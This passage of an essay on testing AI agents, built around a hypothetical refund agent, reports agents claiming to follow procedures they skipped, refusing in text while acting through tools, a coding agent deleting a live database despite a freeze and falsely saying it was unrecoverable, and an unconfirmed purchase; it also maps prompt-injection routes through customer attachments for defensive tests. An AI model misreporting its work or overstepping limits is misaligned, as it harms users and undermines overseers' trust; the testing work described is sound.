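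Independent auditors and penalties for false evidence can deter fraud, but they would not help with the two-minute meeting, because nobody lied. The requirement itself has to change, for example by asking which security decisions the board made and whether staff carried them out. Requirements that a document can satisfy do also make fraud easier, since fabricating minutes takes far less effort than holding a useful meeting.

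### When an agent supplies the document

An AI agent can also claim to have done work it has not done. The refund agent might record "photo checked, damage confirmed" without opening the photo. An assessor who read only those notes would pass the agent.

In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) measured this kind of mismatch by comparing what agents said they would do with logs of their tool calls. The gap is the share of sessions in which an agent agrees to follow a procedure, minus the share in which its log shows that it did. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files by reading each one individually. With the default prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions and complied in none, a gap of 100 percentage points. No model read any files individually in the 60 default-prompt sessions.

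That result is less damning than it sounds, because it seems to have depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Shin gives the default prompt as "check these files", which does not specify a method. If the models received no clearer instruction, reading the files in a batch was reasonable. When the prompt prohibited batch reading, four of the six models read between 90% and 100% of the files individually, while Llama 3.3 70B read 10% and GPT-4o read none. Even a warning that the deadline was tomorrow, which is a reason to hurry, increased individual reading in all six models.

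The comparison between tasks is more useful. When Shin asked agents to record a reason for each decision, compliance averaged 97%. When they had to find and mask private data before analysing a file, it averaged 4%, even though they had no batch tool to use as a shortcut. Shin attributes this to training that rewards the text people can see but not the steps behind it. This is plausible, but the comparison did not vary the training, and the tasks differ in other ways. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current agents may do better.

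Nine non-expert raters read only the agents' text, and their majority vote recognised none of 15 sessions in which the agent had followed the procedure. Language models did somewhat better as judges, averaging 40% to 53% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing. Automatic scoring of the tool-call logs was at least 95% accurate. Shin also offers a proof that no reader can detect the gap from text alone. But the proof covers only the part of an agent's behaviour that its text does not predict, and does not show how large that part is.

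### Requiring evidence of actions

Someone who favours checklists can reply that these cases call for better requirements. The shop could require a log entry showing that the agent opened the photo before it paid, instead of accepting the agent's note. It could also have a script add up the payments on each order, which would make split refunds much easier to detect. AIUC-1 already goes some way in this direction, with technical tests and a review of production code and logs.

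This works well for actions that the author can name in advance and that leave a trace. The software that runs the tools should write the log, since an agent that keeps its own record could describe steps it never took. The shop would also have to test conversations in which the agent has a reason to split a refund, because a script that adds up payments will find nothing wrong if every customer asks for €30.

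A log can show that the agent opened the photo, but not that the damage in the photo justified the refund. The log entry is also subject to Goodhart's law. If a certificate depends on the entry, a vendor can set up the scaffold to open every photo automatically, and the entry will appear even if the agent ignores the photo.

Better evidence also helps little with failures that nobody has imagined, and some questions will still need human judgement. To find out whether the refund agent makes sensible exceptions, the shop needs to have experienced staff read whole conversations and accept that they will sometimes disagree. It could have two people judge each conversation separately and record where they differ, which would at least show which parts of the refund policy are unclear.

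## Deciding what to test: the whole agent in its setting

Testing against a list of known requirements will keep missing failures like the split refund. A tester can find more of these failures by starting from what the agent can do, then asking who could get it to do the wrong thing. The answers determine which tools, data, users and conditions the test has to include.

### From powers to tests

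The work goes in four steps:

1. List every action the agent can take and everything it reads. Take the list from the actual permissions of its tools, because the prompt describes only what the agent should do.
2. Trace each route from an untrusted input, meaning anything an outsider can write or alter, to an action with consequences.
3. For each route, name the harm that could follow and the control that should prevent it.
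4. Write a test that must fail if someone removes the control.

The refund agent reads customers' emails, their attachments, and the delivery notes they type at checkout, which appear in the order record. It can pay a refund, send a reply, or ask a member of staff to approve a larger refund. These three inputs and three actions make nine routes from customer text to a consequential action. The shop's checklist covered only the three that start from the text of an email.

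Switching off a control and repeating a test shows whether the control caused the pass. On line 1 of the checklist, the agent asked for approval when a tester requested €350. If the tester switched off the refund tool's limit and sent the same email, the agent would probably ask for approval again, because the instruction to do so is in its prompt. Line 1 would pass either way, so it gives no evidence that the limit works. To test the limit, the tester has to send a €350 payment straight to the refund tool, bypassing the model. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) recommend tests of this kind for every route to a powerful action.

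The shop still needs to run whole conversations to see how often the model attempts something the software has to block, and what the model tells the customer afterwards. The table covers five of the nine routes.

| Route | Harm | Control | Test that fails without the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to refund | The agent pays €540 for a sofa in three parts, without approval | The refund tool adds up all payments on an order and blocks a total above €200 without approval | Send the tool three payments of €180 on one order; it must refuse the second |
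| Attachment to refund | A planted instruction sends money to a fraudster | The tool pays only the card that paid for the order | Send the tool a payment to another card; it must refuse |
| Delivery note to reply | The agent gives a stranger another customer's address | The lookup tool returns only the sender's own orders | In one customer's conversation, look up another customer's order; the tool must return nothing |
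| Email to approval request | The agent repeats a false claim that the shop has refunded nothing, and staff approve | The approval screen shows earlier refunds from the payment records | Submit that claim for an order with €180 already refunded; the reviewer must reject it |
| Attachment to reply | A planted instruction makes the agent promise money the shop does not owe | One sentence in the prompt | Send the attachment many times with and without the sentence; false promises must be rarer with it |

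The last row shows that some routes have little protection. If the agent makes as many false promises with the sentence as without it, the sentence is not working as a control. If it makes none in either case, the model may resist the planted instruction on its own, or the instruction may be too weak to test the sentence. A tester can settle the first three rows with a few direct calls to the tools, but the last row takes repeated trials and a determined attacker.

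### A scope statement for the refund agent

Once the tests have run, the shop should write down what they covered and what they left out. Its statement might read:

> These results cover the refund agent with the model, prompt and tools in the 1 December release. It ran on a copy of the payment system with the same permissions as the live one. Testers wrote in English and German, attached photos and PDF files, and kept each conversation to 20 messages. The tests did not cover other languages, spreadsheets, conversations that a customer resumes days later, two customers writing about the same order, or several requests in one session. Nobody tested whether a delivery note can trigger a refund. The results no longer apply if the model, the prompt, a tool or a permission changes.

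A reader can use the omissions to decide what to test next. For example, one omission is sessions with several requests, in which small agents began to pay refunds that no manager had approved. The shop could test such sessions before release, or start each request in a fresh session so that the condition never arises.

The rule for when results lapse is harder to get right. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts that called for cause-and-effect analysis of the whole system before sign-off. They treat which updates should trigger a new certification as a research question. Until that is settled, a strict rule is safer, and the shop can limit the work by automating the direct calls to the tools and repeating them after every change.

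### What open-source projects test

Few projects appear to test their agents this way. Dai and colleagues examined 157 open-source agents on the code-sharing site GitHub that each had at least 100 stars, or user bookmarks, in May 2026. Reviewers read the code, settings, documentation and tests. They recorded where each agent could act, what safeguards limited it, what tests existed, and which chains of steps could lead to a sensitive action.

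Of the projects, 137 had ordinary software tests and 95 had tests for security or safety. About half, 78, had some way to evaluate the agent's behaviour, such as a benchmark or a red-team scenario. Only eight had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks.

In 45 projects, the reviewers traced a chain from untrusted material, such as a web page or a file, to a later action by the agent. Dai and colleagues report that 97.8% of the projects with this problem, apparently 44 of the 45, had no matching adversarial test. But 39 of the 45 had some form of approval or authorisation, so most had built a control without testing it against hostile input.

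Other gaps were smaller. Among the projects that needed tests of multi-step behaviour, 52.4% had none, and 39.7% of those with powerful actions lacked security or safety tests. All these figures are shares of projects. A project with one tested route and ten untested ones counts as having a test, so the share of untested routes could be higher.

Dai and colleagues also found that 152 projects gave the agent several ways to do similar things. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, can work through shell commands, file tools, a browser and plug-ins, and a check on one may not cover the others. The refund agent would have the same problem if the shop let it issue store credit too, because a limit on card refunds would not stop it from giving away €540 in vouchers. Dai and colleagues advise developers to attach each control to the thing it protects, such as money or a file, so that the control applies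 however the agent reaches that thing.

The study's reviewers saw only public files, so they would have missed tests that a company runs privately. They used a language model to help find material and did not measure how often two reviewers would agree on a label. The labels can also miss partial protection. Browser-use, an agent that operates a web browser, counts as lacking an injection test, although its developers test that it cannot visit blocked sites and that it filters out sensitive data. Those protections would limit the damage from a successful injection. Even so, the gap is wide enough that it would remain if a fair number of the labels were wrong.

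### Testing a part and concluding about the whole

Testing a single part of an agent takes few resources, and the cause of a failure is usually easy to find. The results become misleading when someone applies them to the whole agent.

The most common shortcut is to test the model without its tools, by asking it to do something forbidden and reading its reply. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that all six models they tested sometimes refused a request in text while carrying it out through a tool call. Even with prompts that stressed safety, 219 such cases remained. If the refund agent did this, it would send an email declining the refund and pay out €180 a second later, and a tester who read only the email would record a pass.

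*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat with tool use on 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted its safety with tools. In some cases, the gap reached 66% of the requests the model had refused in chat. In four of the five models studied, the internal signal behind refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Artificially restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, so the weaker signal cannot fully explain them. Training a model to refuse more firmly in chat may not make it much safer with tools.

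Cartagena and Teixeira also tried having software enforce rules while the agent ran. This reduced information leaks in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls. The shop therefore needs to test with both direct calls to its tools and whole conversations, because a block can stop every forbidden call while the model keeps attempting them.

Testers can also include the tools but leave out their real permissions. Suppose the shop connects the agent to a dummy payment tool that returns "paid" for every request. The test shows which payments the agent requests, but not which ones the live tool would allow. In TechTarget's *AI agent security*, Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance says that "instruction is not containment". If the agent must not reach a system, something other than the model has to stop it, and testers can check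 that barrier only in a setup that includes it.

People can also keep relying on a test result after the version tested has been replaced. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser for a person and was then powered by a model based on GPT-4o. OpenAI later switched Operator to a model based on o3 but kept GPT-4o for the version it offered to developers through its API. It gave the new model extra training on when to ask for confirmation, which may well have improved it. But a buyer with the January results would have needed to check which version they described.

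### One agent without the others

The shop might later divide the work among three agents, one to read the email, one to check the order and one to pay. Each agent could pass its own tests while leaving the running total for another to check.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied how such a division affects safety. They compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. They repeated the comparison with five Claude models, usually running each combination of model and set-up about 30 times.

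In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27. At $4,000 per treatment and $500 per discharge, the average cost would be at least $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

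Teams gave up more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The pattern reversed on a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while keeping out misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A tester could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the model's results as a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

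Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. A language model read the records of each run and noted whether any agent had tried the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients, or attempted a fix. Teams did each of these less often, and the three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. This model knew how each run had ended, which could have biased its judgement, although it had to quote evidence for every label. The explanation was weaker for the recommender, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

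Reviews by fellow coders, by dedicated reviewers and by the manager did not work reliably, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems across the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with the more capable models on the sepsis task. The best results came when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work, and one coder was made responsible for its overall safety, with authority to change any file. Together, these changes brought the teams close to the single agent in nearly every case, though the Opus 4.6 team stayed 8 points behind on the recommender.

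The written requirements alone helped only a little and did not lead agents to test more. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made each coder more cautious in its own part, while the safety lead ensured that someone checked the whole. In another set of tasks, where agents wrote consulting proposals, a similar pairing of a document with an independent ethics lead also worked best for Opus 4.1.

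These findings come from one developer's models and from tasks with deliberately incompatible goals, so they do not show that every team of agents is less safe. In the experiment with the $1,200 refund request, the multi-agent set-up had the highest pass rate. A refund limit is a clearer rule than a trade-off between cost and missed sepsis. The shop should make the paying agent responsible for the total on each order, then test all three agents together.

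### Two failures in use

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a business community. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was using the agent to build an app and had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin he could not restore the data, but he later did.

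According to SaaStr, the development and live versions of the app shared one database, which the agent could access directly. Lemkin had not known this. He had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but nothing in the software enforced the freeze. The details come mainly from SaaStr, though Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and said this "should never be possible".

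A list of the agent's actual permissions would have exposed the problem, because it would have included deleting live data. A tester could then have declared a freeze on a copy of the app and sent a delete command. The copy would have lost its data on the first attempt, with no need to wait for the agent to misbehave. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which removes this route to deleting live data. It also added a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything, but SaaStr doubts that this is an enforced freeze. The test should also have covered recovery, since a tester who had practised restoring the database would have known that the agent's statement was wrong.

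Operator's unauthorised purchase is a less clear-cut case. In a *Washington Post* column that the NZ Herald reprinted, a journalist describes asking the agent to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He logged in to grocery services for it, which also gave it access to his saved payment cards. He said the agent could add eggs to a basket to check the final price, then left his computer. The agent bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 without asking him to confirm. Fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, the sum recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*.

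OpenAI had tested for this risk. Its *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, across 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the agent asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it. In earlier tests without safeguards, it made 13 errors on 100 typical tasks. Five were more serious, including ordering the wrong item for delivery. OpenAI therefore released the agent knowing that it sometimes failed to ask for confirmation, the kind of failure that cost the journalist $31.43.

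A wider scope could still have helped. The outside testers had instructions to avoid tasks that might cause real harm, and OpenAI acknowledged that their findings might not show the worst case. This rule probably discouraged testing with a real grocery account and a saved card. Tracing the steps from a request for prices to a payment would also have shown how much depended on the model, which was itself supposed to ask for confirmation. A tester looking for a control to switch off would have had reason to ask for one separate from the model, such as a pause in the browser before any payment.

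### The cost of wide scope, and where to begin

Testing the whole agent makes the results harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that widening a test from a model to a system to several agents adds "a lot more sources of variance". If the refund agent fails 6 of 100 conversations one week and 11 the next, the cause could be chance, a different simulated customer, a slow order database or a change to the prompt. A test that calls the refund tool directly avoids these sources of variance.

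Testing a wide scope also takes time that testers may not have. NPR reports that the non-profit SecureBio narrowed its pre-release assessment of an OpenAI model because it had only a few working days. Realistic conditions can be dangerous too. TechTarget describes cybersecurity tests in July 2026 in which UK AISI found unsanctioned activity in 10 of 122 runs, some of it involving real people and organisations. The shop should therefore copy its permissions exactly but keep real money and customers out of the test.

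Reuel's objection is a good reason to keep narrow tests, but they do not replace wide ones. A consistent result from a model without tools is of little use to a shop whose agent pays out money. It makes sense to run the narrow tests first, then run the whole agent on the routes that matter most. When a whole conversation fails, the tester can find out why by retesting the parts, changing one thing at a time.

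To choose those routes, the shop can use three criteria that Randall Hunt, chief technology officer of the consultancy Caylent, gave TechTarget for deciding how much freedom an agent should have: how much damage an action could do, whether it can be reversed, and how visible it is. By these criteria, leaks of customer data come first and split refunds second, since split refunds at least show up in the payment records. False promises come third because they usually cost less to correct and soon come to light when the customer asks for the money.

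Building controls into the agent's tools also reduces the amount of testing needed. A refund tool that adds up the payments on each order protects against split refunds whether the request came from an email, an attachment or a delivery note, so the shop can test all three routes with one set of direct calls to the tool. A lookup tool that returns only the sender's orders does the same for leaks of other customers' order data. The shop can then use most of its long test conversations for the routes where only the model's behaviour can prevent harm, starting with the false promises that a single sentence in the prompt is meant to prevent.

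## Counting trials: what a clean test result can and cannot show

The shop must now decide how many of those long test conversations to run. A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same message, so one good run shows only that the agent can behave well. Many runs without a failure are much better evidence, and a short formula gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after them.

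### Why one pass says little

When testers repeat a task, the same model often passes on some runs and fails on others. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), 12 models attempted 73 tasks on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, three times each. In 268 of the 876 pairings of model and task (30.6%), the model had at least one success and one failure, so a single run could have produced either result. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern over five runs. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, only 12 passed every time.

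### The bound for zero failures

Let p be the chance that the agent fails in any one run. The chance of a clean run is then 1 − p, and if the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent passes all n independent test runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than a few dozen runs, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The limit is still high after a small test. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50.

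| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a month at that limit, in 200,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 190,000 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 27,800 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 11,600 |
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

Lines 1 to 3 of the shop's checklist each rest on a single email, so they belong in the top row.

An agent that never fails would also produce 300 clean runs, so the limit is not an estimate of the failure rate. But an agent that fails 1% of the time would produce 300 clean runs in about one in 20 such tests, so the shop cannot rule out 2,000 failures a month.

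The shop would need about 30,000 clean conversations to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and few testers could run that many. A few direct calls can test a limit built into the refund tool, so the shop should keep large numbers of runs for failures that only the model's behaviour can prevent.

A clean record can still be strong evidence about common failures, but it can be nearly worthless for rare ones. Kaur calculates that 520 clean runs are about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if it is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. The clean record therefore does little to distinguish the two lower rates.

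If a failure appears, the tester needs more runs to support the same claim. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing control systems trained by trial and error, calculates that supporting a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three.

The shop should fix the number of runs in advance and report every batch, including any it throws away because it blames a failure on the simulated customer. An agent with a 1% failure rate gets through 300 runs without a failure about once in 20 batches, so a shop that keeps restarting will eventually get a clean batch. Repairing the agent is a legitimate reason to start a new count, but if the repair does nothing, the new batch only gives the same agent another chance to pass.

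### What the bound assumes

The formula holds only if the runs are independent, the test cases resemble those in real use, and the system stays the same.

Testers often break the independence assumption by writing many versions of a few scenarios. Suppose the shop produces its 300 conversations by rewording 12 scenarios 25 times each. If the agent correctly handles a claim for a broken lamp, it will probably handle the same claim in slightly different words, so the extra versions add little evidence. Kaur recommends a standard correction, dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

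With 25 versions per scenario and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 runs then carry about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to about 3.4%. If all versions of a scenario always gave the same result, the shop would effectively have 12 trials and a limit of 22%. The correction is approximate, so Kaur advises using a statistical model of the correlation for a formal report.

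Multiplying failure rates can go wrong for the same reason. If the shop adds a second agent to check the first, and each misses 1% of violations, both will miss 1 in 10,000 only if their failures are independent. But Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

Unrepresentative test cases are a more serious problem, because running more of them does not fix it. A shop that tests its agent on 300 polite emails in English cannot be sure how the agent will handle angry emails with attachments. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the test sets resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show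 how well the test sets represent attacks. The shop could draw its test cases from past customer emails, with personal data removed.

Copying the real mix of cases would waste most of the runs on conversations where little can go wrong. Suppose 2% of conversations, or 4,000 a month, involve a claim above €200. A random sample of 300 would include about six of them. If all six runs are clean, the limit is still 39%, or nearly 1,600 mishandled large claims a month. If the shop instead draws all 300 cases from the large claims, a clean result lowers the limit to 1%, or 40 a month. The shop then needs a separate sample of the other 196,000 conversations and must weight each group by its real share before combining the results.

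Under the shop's scope statement, results already lapse when the agent changes. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability is also valid only while the operating conditions stay much the same. A holiday sale, for example, can change those conditions by bringing in thousands of buyers with unfamiliar kinds of complaint.

A limit on the risk per attempt also does not directly limit the risk from someone who can keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent has tried each step ten times and never succeeded. Under its model, this record supports the conclusion that the agent has at most a 1% risk of completing the task over 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start, but over only 10 attempts if it keeps its progress.

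A buyer cannot check any of these assumptions from "0%" alone. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that 0% may not even mean zero failures if the number of trials or the rounding rule is not reported. One failure in 300 trials, for example, rounds to 0%. A buyer should ask for the exact number of failures and trials, what counted as one trial, and how many versions of each scenario the tester used.

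The meaning of a published figure can depend on the unit counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic, which tested its Claude 2 model on 328 harmful prompts and reported problems with four. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that led to problems but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

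### When the grader misses violations

With 300 conversations of 20 messages each to check, the shop will probably use a language model to judge whether each run was clean. If this grader catches only 60% of violations, an agent that fails at rate p appears to fail at rate 0.6p. The upper limit therefore becomes about 3/(0.6n). For 300 runs, that is 1.7%, or roughly 3,300 failures a month. The shop would need about 500 apparently clean runs to bring the limit back to 1%.

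A grader that relies on what the agent reports can easily do worse than 60%. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built Thinkingbox, a set of 507 simulated business tasks that include refunds, bookings and insurance claims. After each run, software compares the final database with the correct result. Of 79,853 failed runs, 84.86% ended with what looked like a normal closing message. In 67.24% of the failed runs, the agent had also changed some record and its last tool call had returned no error, so the run still looked successful.

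A grader using all of those signs would catch about a third of the failures. If a refund test had the same miss rate, 300 apparently clean runs would put an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate. The shop can do much better by checking the payment records directly. They would show a split refund regardless of how the agent described it.

For violations that appear only in the text, such as false promises, the shop has to test its grader. It can plant known violations in recorded conversations and count how many the grader finds. CXBench instead had an expert confirm the failures a grader flagged, but that check cannot reveal the failures the grader missed. The shop should also count each kind of violation separately. A grader that finds every leaked address but no false promises could still catch 60% of violations overall, and even a million runs with it would not reveal a false promise.

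### Failure modes that have not appeared yet

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of failures of any kind, but only if the test found none. A long test of a real agent usually finds some. The shop can fix those, but it still needs to know how likely the next conversation is to produce a new kind of failure.

Biologists face the same question when they estimate how many animals belong to species they have not yet seen. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a classic estimate, which is the share of observations whose type has appeared exactly once. If six kinds of failure each occur once in 1,000 test conversations, the estimated chance that the next conversation contains a new kind is 6/1,000, or 0.6%.

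*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a rule for when to stop testing. After every run, the method recalculates an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. The limits are valid simultaneously throughout the test, so the tester can check after each run and stop as soon as the limit is low enough. Doing this with an ordinary confidence limit would make it too likely that the test stops early by luck. On records of real coding agents, the method gave tighter limits than simple versions based on Good's estimate.

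The basic method requires independent cases drawn from real use, and someone has to decide when two failures are the same kind. Li, Hays and colleagues also extend it to test cases sampled differently from real use, and to cheap automated graders backed by some accurate labels. Both extensions would suit the shop. But the limit covers only how often new failures occur, not how serious they are, so the next one could be a misspelt name or a leaked address.

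### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

A single pass rate also does not show how an agent fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which covers general-assistant work such as finding information on the web and in files, and only 26 from τ-bench, the customer-service test. Those 26 were airline tasks that an earlier review had found free of errors.

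They used twelve metrics in four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use similar actions, follow them in a similar order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, separates successes from failures, and does well on a score that combines the two |
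| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

The team ran each task five times. For each task, outcome consistency is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded, and the final score is the average over all tasks. Five successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the outcome is the same in every run. An earlier version of the formula wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results, so consistency scores from the February 2026 preprint are too low.

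Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows agents' accuracy ranging from 16.7% to 80.0% and their outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 on consistency, mostly because it failed the same tasks each time. Most agents handled tool faults well. Rewording the instructions caused more problems, and scores on that test ranged from 0.76 to 0.96.

The agents were poor at recognising their own failures. The tracker measures this as the chance that an agent gives higher confidence to a task it got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The agents scored from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent was among those at 0.54. A shop that planned to send only low-confidence cases to its staff would therefore miss many errors.

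Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that it improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. The comparison depends partly on how they built the scores, which they acknowledge could be built differently, and they used only one scaffold per benchmark. In *New Paper*, an essay on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that reliability is not necessarily improving slowly just because accuracy is improving faster, and that a linear trend would reach full reliability in about three years. They doubt the trend will stay linear, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

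They also suggest that an agent acting alone in high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. For the shop, that means 200 failures a month at 99.9% and two at 99.999%.

### Success several times in a row

Even when an agent has a high success rate, the chance that every run succeeds falls quickly as the number of runs grows. If the refund agent handles 95% of conversations correctly, the chance that it handles all of the next eight correctly is 0.95^8, or 66%. At 99%, the chance is 92%.

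This calculation applies to eight unrelated conversations. If eight customers make the same request, the result depends on how the failures are spread across requests. An agent that fails 5% of the time on every request has a 66% chance of serving all eight correctly. An agent that always fails on the same 5% of requests, and never on others, has a 95% chance. Both agents have the same average failure rate, but the second is easier to manage because the shop can find the difficult requests and send them to staff.

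Newer models differ greatly in this respect. Li, Ko and colleagues ran each of their 507 business tasks 20 times per model:

| Model | Success rate per run | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 102 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have almost the same average success rate, but GPT-6 Astra had more than twice as many tasks that it passed in every trial. It also had far more tasks that it never passed. Both models are newer than most that Rabanser and colleagues tested, and the results suggest that consistency can rise sharply without a higher average success rate.

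*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, reports a similar result for GPT-6 Astra. The model earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. But Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. A programmer who can try several times and check the results might prefer Claude Opus 5.5. A refund agent gets one attempt with each customer, so the shop should care more about success on every run.

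### Equal failure rates, unequal harm

Suppose two versions of the refund agent each fail once in 1,000 conversations, or 200 times a month. One version overpays by €5 each time, which costs the shop €1,000 a month. The other pays €540 without approval each time, which comes to €108,000 a month. A test that counted only failures would give them the same score.

Rabanser and colleagues account for severity in their safety score by multiplying how often the agent breaks a rule by how bad the violations are, and subtracting the result from 1. The formula is 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm). S_comp, for compliance, is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. For each task with a violation, a language model rates the severity, and the worst violation receives a weight of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high. S_harm is 1 minus the average of those weights.

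Newer models broke fewer rules, and most violations were low or medium in severity. On τ-bench, the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund, which is what the shop has to worry about. The grader was GPT-4o, an older model, and any violations it missed would make the agents look safer than they were.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have an excellent average. They recommend treating safety as a separate requirement that good scores elsewhere cannot offset.

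Their safety score has a milder form of the same problem. Two agents on Princeton's tracker each complied in 96% of tasks and have a safety score of 0.98, although the average severity weight of their violations was 0.29 for one and 0.55 for the other. An agent that committed only high-severity violations, in 1% of tasks, would score 0.99, and so would one that committed only low-severity violations, in 4% of tasks. The weights also treat the worst violation as only four times as bad as a minor one, but leaking an address is far more than four times as bad as overpaying by €5.

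The shop should therefore count failures at each level of severity separately and decide how many of each it could accept. It might tolerate 200 small overpayments a month, but even two leaked addresses could be too many. Two leaks in 200,000 conversations is a rate of 1 in 100,000, and it would take about 300,000 clean runs to support a rate that low. But it would take only a few calls to test the lookup tool's block on addresses held in order records.

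## Testing against attackers who adapt

A fraudster, unlike an ordinary customer, chooses messages to exploit the agent and rewrites the ones that fail. Suppose one ordinary conversation in ten million contains a wording that makes the refund agent promise money the shop does not owe. At 200,000 conversations a month, that would happen about once in four years. A test of 30,000 typical conversations would almost certainly miss it. The resulting upper limit on the failure rate, one in 10,000, would be correct for ordinary customers but not for a fraudster who found the wording and used it every day.

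Testing on typical cases therefore doesn't show how much a deliberate attacker can achieve. The shop needs a tester who searches for the damaging wording as a fraudster would, changing the attack in response to what the agent does.

### Why replaying known attacks is not enough

A cheaper option is to collect attacks that have worked before and send them to the agent. The shop should do this after every release, because old faults can return. But developers can train a model against the same collection, and a good score then mainly shows that the agent resists attacks its developers already knew about.

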